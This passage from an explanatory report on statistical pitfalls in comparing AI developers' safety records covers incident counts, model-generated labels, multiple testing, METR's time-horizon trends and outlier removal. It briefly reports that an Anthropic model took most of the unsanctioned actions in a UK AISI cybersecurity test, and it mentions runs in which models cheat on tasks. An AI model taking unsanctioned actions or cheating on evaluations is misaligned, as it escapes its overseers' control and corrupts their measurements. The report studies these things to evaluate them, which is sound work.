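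A stricter rule would instead raise the headline figure, the share of incidents never disclosed. In a check of 94 incidents that the study had counted as disclosed before and after, one language model found a passage describing the harm for the same kind of system in only 46. Most of the others rested on general statements such as Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed." If those 94 are typical, requiring a specific passage would raise the share never disclosed to roughly 70%. A company could cite 26% and a critic about 70% from the same incidents and filings.

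### Labels from language models

Language models did most of the labelling in the filings study because reading thousands of incidents by hand is slow. Claude Opus 5.5 coded every incident and had to support each label with an exact quotation. On 100 incidents, its agreement with a human coder was 0.92 across the labels. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, coded a 10% sample. Over three runs, agreement between the two models ranged from 0.88 to 0.90 on the type of risk, but from 0.66 to 0.84 on the deployer.

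The 0.92 figure combines several labels, so it does not measure how reliably the model identifies the deployer, the label that matters most in a comparison of companies. The two models also come from the same developer and may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with a person.

MIT compared eight models' labels with those its two reviewers settled on after discussion. When assigning incidents to the AI Act's risk levels, four of the eight models agreed with the reviewers less often than chance would predict. The choice of model alone could therefore change which incidents count as high-risk. MIT then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to study the models' errors and suggest five clarifications to the prompt. With all five added, Opus 4.6 agreed with the reviewers' settled labels at least as closely as the two reviewers agreed with each other on all five classification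 schemes.

This evidence is encouraging but weak, because MIT tested the prompt on the same 10 incidents it used to improve it. Where each incident has one label, a single changed answer moves the score by 10 percentage points. A model that gets 8 of 10 right has a 95% confidence interval for its accuracy of 44% to 97%. The comparison also favours the models, since a label agreed by two people is usually more consistent than one person's first judgement. MIT acknowledges the small sample and plans to keep a separate set of incidents for later checks. It also plans to relabel the whole database, which could change the tracker's past trends even if the incidents stay the same.

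MIT revised its prompt to match human judgement, but an analyst could use the same procedure to reach a preferred conclusion. Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, compare this to trying different statistical analyses until one gives a low p-value. Their paper is an opinion piece without an experiment. They advise researchers to avoid language models for most data analysis, but that is hard to do with 9,001 incidents, and MIT's reviewers show that human labels can be unreliable too.

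A small change to the prompt can reverse which developer has more serious incidents. In an invented example, two developers have 20 incidents each. The first has 4 that caused injury or financial loss and 10 that caused only distress, while the second has 7 that caused injury or financial loss and 3 that caused only distress. The first developer has more serious incidents (14 to 10) if the prompt counts distress as serious, but fewer (4 to 7) if it does not.

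### What to divide by

Even with a settled count, the choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. Developers J and K below are invented.

| | J | K |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in a year | 12 | 6 |
| Users | 100 million | 20 million |
| Messages in a year | 20 billion | 30 billion |
| Incidents per 10 million users | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Incidents per billion messages | 0.6 | 0.2 |

K's incident rate is 2.5 times J's per user but only a third of J's per message, because K's users average 1,500 messages a year and J's average 200.

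The choice also affects statistical significance. J handles 40% of the messages but has 12 of the 18 incidents, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.04. K has more incidents per user, but the p-value for that difference is about 0.13. K could truthfully announce that it has significantly fewer incidents per message and omit the per-user comparison.

The best denominator depends on the purpose. Incidents per user is more useful to a customer choosing a product, while incidents per message better reflects how often the system fails. Both rates can leave out people who are harmed without using the product. Richards and colleagues found that 39% of incidents harmed members of the public going about ordinary civic life and 35% harmed users.

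### Why the yearly totals rise

The AI Incident Database's total rose from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. Random variation is an unlikely explanation for a change this large, but the totals do not show what caused it. The number of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harmful events per unit of use × share of harmful events recorded

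If use doubled and the share of harmful events recorded rose by a quarter, the same totals would mean that harmful events per unit of use fell by 38%. If use rose by 20% and the share recorded stayed the same, the rate would have risen by 29%. Without measurements of use and coverage, an analyst can choose assumptions that make AI look either safer or more dangerous.

Stanford HAI notes that the OECD monitor also shows a sharp increase. Growing press attention could still be a cause, because both databases depend on news reports. The share of incidents recorded also depends on who submits reports. Richards and colleagues found that a handful of contributors had submitted hundreds of reports each, and that the most active were current or former editors. They suspect this helps explain why seven incidents concern police use of one gunshot-detection product, ShotSpotter.

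A survey of business leaders by Stanford's AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey does not depend on press coverage, but it does rely on organizations to recognize and admit their incidents. The share of organizations reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those reporting incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. Press coverage is unlikely to explain that rise, but heavier use of AI within those organizations could.

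## Choosing the model after seeing the data

After settling on an incident count for each developer, an analyst still has to make other choices, such as the safety measure, the controls, the years and the shape of the curve. All of these choices, including the incident count, make up the specification. Choosing the rest of the specification after looking at the data tends to produce p-values that are too small and confidence intervals that miss the true value too often. This can happen even when the analyst runs only one test and reports it honestly.

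### How a single test can mislead

Suppose an analyst has two defensible incident rates for each of eight developers, one per user and one per message. The analyst plots both against safety scores, decides that the rate with the clearer pattern must be the better measure, and tests only that one. If neither rate is related to the safety scores, each has a 5% chance of giving a significant correlation. If the two rates are also unrelated to each other, picking the stronger correlation raises the chance of a false positive to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, the same as running both tests and reporting the stronger result.

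A p-value depends on the rule for choosing the test as well as the test itself. If an analyst chooses messages as the unit of analysis after seeing the data, a p-value computed as if that choice had been fixed in advance does not account for the datasets that would have led the analyst to choose users instead.

Running many tests and reporting the best is often called fishing. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, describe a less obvious problem, in which a researcher runs one reasonable test but would have run a different, equally reasonable one if the data had come out differently. They write a preplanned test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for choices such as controls and exclusion rules. With forking paths, those choices depend on the data, so the test is T(y; φ(y)). Both tests can give the same number for a particular dataset, but the p-value that software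 prints is correct only for the preplanned test.

Gelman and Loken give the example of a study of whether stronger men are more opposed to redistributing wealth. The researchers measured arm circumference and found no overall relationship, but the correlation was higher among men of high socioeconomic status. When they used the Danish survey questions for the American participants, this pattern was not significant. It became significant after they dropped two questions that had worked poorly in the United States. Gelman and Loken accept that such decisions can make perfect sense, but point out that these ones depended on the data.

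Gelman and Loken argue that the tests a researcher never ran still matter, because p-values are already about hypothetical data and anyone who relies on them has to consider what the researcher would have done with other data. When two researchers defended their work with details of their analysis, Gelman (2014) answered that even a single analysis can have a multiple comparisons problem.

Experiments on AI models leave even more choices open, and trying another version takes seconds. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency to let an initial number pull a later estimate towards it. She ran 2,430 specifications, varying choices such as the model family, prompt, questions and treatment of outliers. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could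 pick three models that agree and present them as evidence that the effect is general. Some of the range probably reflects real differences between models rather than analysis choices.

Gelman and Loken acknowledge that forking paths matter less when effects are large and measurements are precise. Neither condition holds in a comparison of a dozen developers that uses noisy scores and incomplete incident records.

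### Testing many safety indicators

If an analyst runs k independent tests and no real effects exist, the probability of at least one false positive is

P = 1 − 0.95^k

When no real effects exist, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 23% for five independent tests, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. Under the same conditions, an analyst who tested each of the 35 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index against the incident rates of its eight companies would get 35 × 0.05 = 1.75 false positives on average, and would have an 83% chance of at least one if the indicators were independent.

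In practice the indicators are correlated, which leaves the average of 1.75 false positives unchanged but makes them come in clusters. If every pair of indicators had a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one false positive would fall to roughly 60%. If all 35 were perfectly correlated, the chance would be only 5%, but all 35 would then be significant at once, which an analyst could easily mistake for 35 separate confirmations.

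Searching through many indicators also produces correlations that look impressive. With eight developers and 20 indicators of pure noise, the strongest correlation, positive or negative, is typically about 0.74. With 35 indicators, it is about 0.79. A correlation of 0.79 has a p-value of about 0.02 if the analyst chose the indicator in advance, but the strongest correlation among 35 independent noise indicators is at least that strong half the time.

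Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, measured how much a few ordinary analysis choices raise the false-positive rate. They simulated experiments with 20 people in each of two groups, drawing all the data from the same bell curve so that no real effect existed. For each set of choices, they simulated 15,000 samples and counted how often at least one of the available analyses had a p-value below 0.05.

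| Choice left open | False positives | A similar choice with AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Use either of two outcomes correlated at 0.5, or their average | 9.5% | Incidents per user or per message |
| Add 10 people per group if the first result is not significant | 7.7% | Wait another quarter for more incidents |
| Control for gender, or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% | Control for company size, or not |
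| Run three groups and compare any two, or all three | 12.6% | Leave out developers that release their models openly |

The false positive rate was 14.4% with the first two choices open, 30.9% with the first three, and 60.7% with all four. With all four open, a stricter significance threshold of 0.01 reduced the rate to 21.5%. These rates apply to the simulated experiments and would differ somewhat for comparisons of developers.

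Simmons and colleagues also used such choices in a real experiment to produce an impossible result, that listening to a song made people younger. Twenty students listened to either the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track. After adjusting for the age of each student's father, the researchers could truthfully report that the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger according to their birth dates (p = 0.040).

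### Fitting too many predictors

Analysts often judge a regression by R-squared (R²), the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictors account for. If p predictors have no relationship to the outcome, the average R² over many samples of n units is still

E(R²) = p / (n − 1)

With eight developers, a regression on three useless predictors has an average R² of 3/7, or 0.43. With five predictors the average is 0.71, and with seven R² is exactly 1, because an equation with an intercept and seven slopes can pass through any eight points. This is overfitting, where an equation fits chance patterns in one dataset and predicts new cases badly.

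For the invented developers A to H, a straight line predicting incident rate from safety score accounts for less than 1% of the variation in incident rates. A cubic curve, which uses the score, its square and its cube as three predictors, accounts for 76%. Reporting only the 76% would mislead readers, because with eight developers and three predictors, R² must reach about 0.83 to be significant, and the p-value for this curve is about 0.10.

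The statistician David Freedman studied a common two-step practice in *A Note on Screening Regression Equations* (1983). He generated 100 rows of random numbers with 50 predictors and an unrelated outcome. He ran a regression on all 50 predictors, kept those with p-values below 0.25, and ran a second regression on the same data using only those. He did this ten times. Alexej repeated the simulation 1,000 times with modern software in *Freedman's paradox* (2017).

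In the rerun, the average R² of the first regression was 0.50, about what the formula predicts for noise, and the average p-value for the equation as a whole was also 0.50. The second regression had a lower average R², 0.31, because it used fewer predictors, but its average p-value was 0.011. The software calculated that p-value as if the analyst had chosen the surviving predictors in advance. An analyst who screened 35 safety indicators and then published a regression on the best few would make the same mistake, with far fewer than 100 rows.

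### Penalties for complexity and AICc

One response to overfitting is to subtract credit for each additional predictor. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) adds a penalty to a measure of how badly the equation fits, so lower scores are better. Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, use a version with a correction for small samples, AICc:

AICc = −2 ln L + 2K + 2K(K + 1) / (n − K − 1)

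Here L is the likelihood, which is the probability (strictly, the probability density) of the observed data under the fitted equation, and K is the number of quantities the analyst estimates. In a regression, these are the intercept, each slope and the size of the random variation. The first two terms are the ordinary AIC. The last term is negligible in large samples but dominates when n is close to K.

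| Equation for eight developers | K | AIC penalty | AICc penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average only | 2 | 4 | 6.4 |
| One predictor | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Two predictors | 4 | 8 | 21.3 |
| Three predictors | 5 | 10 | 40 |
| Four predictors | 6 | 12 | 96 |

For developers A to H, the cubic curve's AIC is 5.6 points better than the plain average's, so an analyst using AIC would choose the curve. Under AICc, the curve is 22 points worse. With eight developers, a model with three predictors would need an R² of about 0.985 to beat the average under AICc. This large penalty protects against overfitting, but it also means that the analyst would almost never detect a real relationship involving three factors.

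AICc does not correct for searching among many equations of the same size. All 35 equations with a single safety indicator have K = 3 and so receive the same penalty, which means the indicator with the strongest correlation always has the lowest score. With eight developers, that indicator beats the plain average when its correlation exceeds 0.71 in either direction, almost exactly the threshold for a p-value of 0.05. An analyst who used AICc to search 35 independent noise indicators would therefore find at least one that beats the plain average about 83% of the time.

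### Confidence intervals after selection

Choosing an equation by its fit also undermines the confidence intervals computed afterwards. Suppose an indicator has no true relationship with incidents, and an analyst keeps it only if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is below 0.05 exactly when the 95% interval excludes zero, so every interval the analyst reports for such an indicator misses the true value of zero.

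Lukacs and colleagues tested stepwise selection, which adds and removes predictors one at a time according to their p-values, on generated datasets with 40 rows and 20 predictors unrelated to the outcome. With a threshold of 0.15, the default in a widely used program, the 95% confidence intervals for the selected predictors contained the true value only 41.9% of the time. Selection also exaggerated a weak but real effect. The average estimate was 0.168 when the true slope was 0.05. Lukacs and colleagues warn that ranking equations by AICc and keeping only the best would give similar results.

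Their remedy is to average over equations. They fitted all 1,048,576 combinations of the 20 predictors and gave each a weight of

w = exp(−Δ/2) / Σ exp(−Δ/2)

where Δ is the gap between an equation's AICc and the lowest one, and the sum covers all the equations. A predictor's estimate counts as zero in every equation that omits it. The resulting intervals contained the true value between 94% and 97% of the time. For the weak effect, averaging gave 0.031, which was too low but much closer to 0.05. The test used unrelated predictors, however, while safety indicators overlap, so the meaning of one indicator's slope changes with the others in the equation. Lukacs and colleagues also recommend starting from a short list of equations that theory supports instead of averaging over every possible one.

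The statisticians Hannes Leeb and Benedikt Pötscher showed that no simple formula can correct the confidence intervals, because the distribution of an estimate after selection depends on the unknown true effects. No method can estimate that distribution reliably for all possible effects, even in large samples. *Valid Post-Selection Inference* (2013), by Richard Berk and colleagues, avoids this difficulty by making the intervals wide enough to be valid for every equation the analyst could have selected.

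When data are scarce, that protection makes intervals much wider or tests much less powerful. For one predictor and eight developers, an ordinary 95% interval extends 2.45 standard errors on each side of the estimate. A simple correction for searching over 35 indicators extends it to 5.6 standard errors, which makes the interval 2.3 times as wide. Analysts can instead choose the indicator using half the developers and test it on the other half, but with four developers left for the test, only a correlation stronger than 0.95 would be significant.

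### Correcting for multiple tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 35 indicators, each p-value has to be below 0.05/35, or about 0.0014. The chance of any false positive is then at most 5%, regardless of how the indicators are correlated. With eight developers, a correlation must reach about 0.92 in magnitude to be significant, up from 0.71 without the correction. Even if the true correlation were −0.8, an unusually strong relationship, the chance of detecting it would fall from roughly 70% to under 20%.

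Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and never yields fewer significant results. The analyst sorts the k p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1) and so on, and stops at the first that fails. Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.30. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.01 for all five, so only the smallest passes. Under Holm's method, 0.011 also passes because its threshold is 0.0125, but 0.02 fails against 0.0167. With 35 indicators and eight developers, Holm's method offers little help because the smallest p-value still has to be below 0.0014.

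Permuting the largest statistic takes advantage of the overlap between indicators. The analyst computes all 35 correlations with incident rates and notes the strongest, then repeatedly shuffles the incident rates among the developers, recomputing the correlations and noting the strongest each time. The corrected p-value is the share of shuffles in which the strongest correlation is at least as large as the real one. Shuffling this way keeps each developer's scores together, so the method allows for correlated indicators. The threshold would stay close to 0.71 if the 35 indicators were nearly copies of each other, and would be about as high as Bonferroni's if they were independent.

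Comparisons between groups leave even less room for correction. When four of eight developers meet a yes-or-no standard, the smallest possible two-sided p-value from a permutation test is 2/70, or 0.029, and every other split gives a larger minimum. The Bonferroni threshold for two tests is 0.025, so with two comparisons, no difference between groups of these eight developers could be significant, however large it was.

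By contrast, the gap between Frontier Model Forum members and the other signatories of the White House commitments would stay significant after a Bonferroni correction for up to 200 comparisons.

Some researchers reject routine correction. *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990), an article in an epidemiology journal, argues that reducing false positives makes researchers miss more real effects. It also objects to the assumption that chance is the first explanation for whatever researchers observe. This objection is more persuasive when an analyst publishes every test. Readers can then compare two significant indicators out of 35, for example, with the 1.75 expected by chance, which they could not do if they saw only the best indicator.

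None of these corrections solves the forking-paths problem. Each requires the number of tests, or at least a list of them, but an analyst who ran one test after looking at a graph may not know how many other tests were possible.

### Start dates in METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes one of the best-known trends in AI, which is based on a small number of models. The trend tracks the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It concerns capability rather than safety, but METR has published enough data and alternative analyses to show how much the analytical choices matter.

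METR gives each AI model about 230 tasks, mostly in software and research, and typically lets it try each one eight times. It then fits a curve for the chance of success,

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Finally, METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release dates. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

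In January 2026, METR published new estimates from an enlarged set of tasks and reported doubling times for three periods.

| AI models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

These start dates lead to very different forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new tasks. Reaching 167 hours, about a month of work, would take another 2.7 years at the slowest rate in the table and 1.2 years at the fastest. METR reported all three start dates, but an analyst who wanted to alarm or reassure readers could choose just the one that did so.

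The faster growth since 2023 may be real. METR's 95% interval for that doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which excludes 197. But the interval comes from resampling tasks and attempts, so it does not account for an analyst choosing the start date after seeing where the graph bends. The estimates also rest on few AI models. METR re-estimated only 14 with the new tasks and had to reuse the old estimates for models released before 2023, so the 197-day figure mixes two methods.

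Replacing the old tasks with the new ones also made growth since 2023 look faster, because it lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR considers the new set better but acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for selecting tasks.

### Curve shapes and forecasts

In March 2026, METR tested how much its horizon estimates depend on the success curve by trying several alternatives, including curves that allow occasional failures on very easy tasks and methods that assume no particular formula. For Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon, reasonable methods gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. The 80% horizon, the length of task a model completes four times out of five, differed by a factor of about 2. Estimates for most other AI models were less sensitive to the method because their horizons were further from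 the longest tasks in the set.

With the standard curve, a model's estimated horizon can fall when its record improves. METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the real data, a few failures on easy tasks make the curve slope gently, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper.

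METR also tested each method's predictions by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitting the curve to the rest and predicting success on the missing family. The best predictions came from a simpler version of the standard curve, with one slope shared by all AI models. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently added more noise than information, a mild case of overfitting. Several of the more complicated curves predicted about equally well, so the check did not identify one correct horizon.

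METR replies that most reasonable alternatives to these choices give results within its confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. It considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the curve. This fairly answers the charge that the headline number depends entirely on one formula, but most of the alternatives lowered the 50% horizon, and several could apply at once. Using only the tasks that METR keeps private reduced the Opus 4.6 horizon from 12 hours to about 7, and a further adjustment for errors in task lengths reduced it to 5 hours and 20 minutes, though METR stresses that the size of this last adjustment is very uncertain. How to score runs in which a model cheats is a separate choice about which data to exclude.

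The shape of the trend over time matters much more for forecasts. An independent reanalysis in early 2026 fitted four shapes to METR's newer data: steady exponential growth, two forms of accelerating growth, and growth that levels off. All four fitted about equally well, with the same average prediction error to three decimal places. Under the levelling-off curve, AI models almost never reached a horizon of one month, while under the other three they eventually did. A member of METR objected that some of these shapes would fit the data since 2019 badly. When the reanalysis added the older AI models, the four shapes still fitted about equally well, although all of them fitted a visible bend in the trend poorly.

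Forecasts based on a few AI models can also change when one more is added. In February 2026 a forecaster used benchmark scores to predict the horizons of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex before METR had published them. The prediction relied on eight AI models with known horizons and put Opus 4.6 far ahead, though the two new models shared only one benchmark. Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores, which made a benchmark on which Opus had excelled look easier. When the forecaster refitted the equation, GPT-5.3-Codex moved slightly ahead, even though neither the two models' scores nor the eight known horizons had changed.

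A METR article on the limits of the measure, written by a main contributor to METR's original paper, defends the long-run trend. Horizons have grown by several orders of magnitude since 2019, so whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds hardly affects the slope. The article is more cautious about extrapolating a change in the growth rate. In a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI timelines, a single parameter controls how quickly growth accelerates. Changing it can move the arrival of an AI system that automates coding from 2028 to 2050, and the article notes that few data exist to determine its value.

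## Removing outliers

After choosing a model, an analyst can still change the result by leaving out a developer. Among the invented developers, H has both the highest safety score and the highest incident rate. With all eight developers, the correlation between score and incident rate is −0.08 (p = 0.85). Without H it is −0.89 (p = 0.007), which looks like strong evidence that safer developers have fewer incidents.

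An outlier is an observation far from the rest, or far from the fitted model's prediction. Whether H counts as one depends on which distance the analyst measures. H's incident rate of 12 is not especially far from the rest, since B has 9 and A has 8, but a straight line fitted to the other seven developers predicts a rate of only 2.4 at H's safety score.

### Leverage, residuals and Cook's distance

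A unit's influence is how much an estimate changes when the analyst leaves that unit out. In a regression, influence depends on how unusual the unit's predictor value is and how far the unit lies from the fitted line.

Leverage measures how unusual the predictor is. With one predictor, the leverage of unit i is

h_i = 1/n + (x_i − x̄)² / Σ(x_j − x̄)²

Developer H's safety score is 3.5 points above the average, so its leverage is 1/8 + 12.25/42 = 0.42, compared with an average leverage of 0.25. Developer A, with the lowest score, has the same leverage. But A lies close to the fitted line, so removing it changes the slope only from −0.10 to 0.04.

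A residual, e, is the gap between a unit's actual value and the line. The line through all eight developers predicts 6.4 incidents for H, which leaves a residual of 5.6. This understates how unusual H is, because H itself pulls the line upwards. The externally studentized residual corrects for this by measuring the typical error without the unit in question:

t_i = e_i / [s₍ᵢ₎ · √(1 − h_i)]

Here s₍ᵢ₎ is the typical size of the errors in a regression that omits unit i. For H it is 1.066, so t = 5.583 / (1.066 × 0.764) = 6.9. If the straight line were correct and the errors followed a bell curve, a residual this extreme would have a p-value of about 0.001, or 0.008 after a Bonferroni correction for eight developers. Chance variation around the line is therefore unlikely to explain H's residual. The test cannot show whether H's count is wrong, H differs from the others in some other way, or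 the true relationship is not a straight line.

Cook's distance combines leverage and residual into one measure of influence. Chen and Bien (2017), in *Valid Inference Corrected for Outlier Removal*, give it as

D_i = [e_i² / (p · s²)] × [h_i / (1 − h_i)²]

where p is the number of coefficients, two for a straight line, and s² is the error variance with all units included. For H this is 31.2/19.7 × 0.417/0.340 = 1.9. The measure reflects how far the predictions for all units move when the analyst omits one. Analysts often investigate units with a distance above 1 or above 4/n, which is 0.5 for eight developers.

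### How the rule decides the conclusion

Common outlier rules disagree about H.

| Rule | Value for H | Typical cutoff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations from the mean incident rate | 1.8 | 2 or 3 | Keep |
| Box-plot rule (1.5 interquartile ranges above the upper quartile) | 12 | 13.5 | Keep |
| Externally studentized residual | 6.9 | 2 or 3 | Delete |
| Cook's distance | 1.9 | 0.5 or 1 | Delete |

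An analyst using either of the first two rules will report no relationship between safety scores and incidents, while an analyst using either of the other two will report a strong one. All four rules appear in textbooks, so either analyst could call the choice standard practice.

Small details of a rule can matter as much. Some analysts measure distance from the median in units of the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the observations from their median. H is 2.75 of these units away. Many programs multiply the unit by about 1.48 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which puts H 1.9 units away. With a cutoff of 2, an analyst would therefore delete H only when using the unmultiplied unit.

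The popular three-deviation rule can never remove anything from a sample this small, because an extreme value also inflates the standard deviation. Suppose one unit lies a distance d above the mean. The deviations of the other n − 1 units must add up to −d, and their squares are smallest when they share it equally, which gives a total of d²/(n − 1). The standard deviation s therefore satisfies

s² ≥ [d² + d²/(n − 1)] / (n − 1) = n·d² / (n − 1)²

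and so d/s can be at most (n − 1)/√n. This limit is 2.47 for eight developers, 2.85 for ten and 3.02 for eleven. A three-deviation rule can't delete any of ten or fewer developers, even one with a million incidents. With three yearly totals, no year can be more than 1.15 standard deviations from the mean.

The internally studentized residual, which some programs compute, has a similar limit. It uses an error size estimated from all units, including the suspect one, and can't exceed √(n − p), or 2.45 for a straight line through eight developers. People call both this and the externally studentized residual "studentized residuals". H's internal value is 2.3, so a cutoff of 3 keeps H under the internal version but deletes it under the external one.

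An outlier can also make a normal unit look suspicious. Without H, G lies almost exactly on the line through the other developers. With H included, the line passes well above G, and G's Cook's distance rises to 0.32. Deleting every developer above a cutoff of 2/n, or 0.25, would therefore remove G along with H. Statisticians call this swamping. The opposite problem, masking, occurs when one outlier hides another.

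### Deleting a developer with a control variable

An analyst can remove H's influence without deleting it. Suppose H is the only developer that publishes its own incident reports. The analyst adds this as a control variable:

incident rate = a + b · (safety score) + c · (publishes reports)

The last term is zero for every developer except H, so the value of c can be set to fit H perfectly, and a and b then depend only on the other seven developers. The slope is −0.89 with a p-value of 0.007, the same as if the analyst had deleted H.

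This version looks more convincing than an open deletion. The table of results lists all eight developers, and R² is 0.90, compared with 0.80 when H is deleted. The control also has a sensible justification, because a developer that publishes reports probably has more of its incidents recorded. Even with AICc's heavy penalty for extra predictors, this equation's AICc is about 4 points lower than that of the plain average, which indicates a better model.

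The result can depend on how the analyst codes one other developer. If the analyst also codes G as publishing incident reports, perhaps because it once posted a summary of an outage, the slope becomes −0.56 and the p-value rises to 0.50. A reader should therefore check how many developers have each value of a control variable.

The White House scores have the same problem, because Inflection is the only early signer outside the Frontier Model Forum. In a regression on both early signing and Forum membership, the estimated effect of early signing would be about −4 percentage points, which is Inflection's 36.7% minus the 41% average of the other nine companies outside the Forum.

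### Why the outlier may be the most informative case

H could be an outlier because it records its incidents more thoroughly. If H recorded five times as large a share of its incidents as the other developers did, its actual rate would fit the line through the other seven almost perfectly. In that case the slope without H would be a reasonable estimate, but deleting H would hide the main problem with the data, which is that the other developers' counts are far too low.

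H could also be a developer whose policies score well but do not work. Deleting it would then remove the best available evidence against the claim that developers with high safety scores have fewer incidents. An analyst cannot tell which of these explanations is right from the incident rate alone. They would need to know how H finds and reports incidents, and ideally apply the same detection method to the other developers.

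A developer can have both a high score and recorded problems. Anthropic leads the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, but its Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions in UK AISI's cybersecurity test. Newer Anthropic models did much better in the follow-up experiment. A rule that automatically deleted the top-scoring developer for having too many incidents would discard a case that needs investigation.

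Political scientists argued over a similar case in a sample of 15 industrial democracies. Peter Lange and Geoffrey Garrett (1985) studied economic growth from 1974 to 1980 and concluded that countries did better when they combined strong trade unions with left-wing government. Robert Jackman (1987) objected that the result depended heavily on Norway, which had strong unions, influential left-wing parties and fast growth, but had also begun producing large amounts of North Sea oil.

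Jackman had good reason to doubt Norway as evidence, because oil alone could explain its growth. But leaving out Norway also removes one of the clearest examples of the political combination that Lange and Garrett were studying. Controlling for oil does not fully resolve the dispute. No other country in the sample had as much oil relative to the size of its economy, so the control would have largely the same effect as leaving out Norway.

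Garrett and Lange later analyzed yearly data with Michael Alvarez for 16 countries from 1967 to 1984. This gave them many more observations but only one more country, so the evidence on how national institutions affect growth increased much less than the sample size.

### How removal creates false positives

Removing outliers by a fixed rule keeps an analyst from choosing which units to drop, but it can still produce false positives. In *Outlier removal, sum scores, and the inflation of the type I error*, Bakker and Wicherts (2014) simulated comparisons of two groups using artificial and real psychological test scores. When they removed scores more than two standard deviations from the mean on a short, difficult test, the false-positive rate exceeded 20% instead of the intended 5%. The inflation was particularly severe when researchers could change the cutoff after seeing the results.

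One problem with removing outliers is that ordinary formulas don't adjust for the removal. The remaining data look less variable, so standard errors shrink and small chance differences become significant.

André (2021), in *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis*, found that looking for outliers separately in each group, rather than in all the data together, produced false-positive rates as high as 43%. Recent papers in a leading psychology journal had used both methods. An analyst who compares developers that publish incident reports with those that do not would make this mistake by computing a separate cutoff for each group. André recommends procedures that are blind to the hypothesis, which here could mean one cutoff for all developers.

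A single cutoff is not always safe. Karch (2024), in *Outliers may not be automatically removed*, repeated most of André's simulations, adding a real difference between the groups in some. In others, he kept the averages equal but gave one group four times the variance of the other. He used samples of 50 to 10,000 observations and ran each setting 100,000 times.

| Karch's simulations | No removal | Removal with one cutoff for all data |
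|---|---|---|
| False positives, no real difference, unequal variances | 5% to 7% | 5% to 100% |
| 95% intervals containing the true value, real difference | 93% to 96% | As low as 0% |

False positives were most common with skewed data, where most values are low and a few are very high. In one setting with 250 observations, a three-deviation cutoff gave a false-positive rate of 61%. The group with more variance had more values above the cutoff, so removing them lowered its average more and created a false difference between the groups. With bell-shaped data, the false-positive rate was only slightly too high.

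Incident rates are likely to have both features that caused trouble. They can't fall below zero but have no fixed upper limit, so they tend to be skewed. They also vary more for developers whose systems are used less. If two groups of developers are equally safe but each developer in one group has a quarter as much use, the variance due to chance is four times as large in that group, the same ratio Karch used. Deleting the highest rates would mostly remove unlucky developers from the group with less use and make that group look safer.

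Larger samples did not help in Karch's simulations, because the error in the estimate stayed the same while its confidence interval narrowed. He also tested regressions in which the analyst finds outliers using an equation that leaves out the predictor of interest. This procedure is blind to the hypothesis, but the slopes were still 6% to 13% too small.

*The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches Depends on the Expected Contamination*, a commentary on André, argues that separate cutoffs for each group can perform better than a single cutoff when the single cutoff would worsen an existing selection bias. The right procedure therefore depends on how bad data got into the sample, which analysts of AI incidents rarely know.

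Vankov (2023) found that the same researchers treated outliers differently in studies of the same phenomenon. Such arbitrary choices raise the false positive rate and make selective reporting easier.

None of these simulations used samples as small as eight developers, so their error rates do not apply directly here. But they show that deleting outliers can do harm even when it follows a published rule.

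### Correcting the p-value after a deletion

The p-value of 0.007 for the seven remaining developers would be correct if the analyst had excluded H before seeing any incident rates. If the analyst would have deleted whichever developer did not fit the pattern, there were nine possible analyses, one with all eight developers and one without each of them. A Bonferroni correction gives 9 × 0.0068 ≈ 0.06. This correction is valid however the analyst chose which developer to delete, including by inspecting a graph, provided the analyst would never have deleted more than one. If the analyst might also have deleted two, there were another 28 possible analyses.

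Chen and Bien offer a more precise correction for specific rules. They call the usual practice "detect-and-forget" because the analyst detects and deletes outliers, then computes p-values as if the data had never contained them. Their method compares the result only with hypothetical datasets in which the rule would have deleted the same units. It works for several common rules, including a fixed cutoff for Cook's distance. They note that the calculation may be impossible when an analyst identifies outliers by eye.

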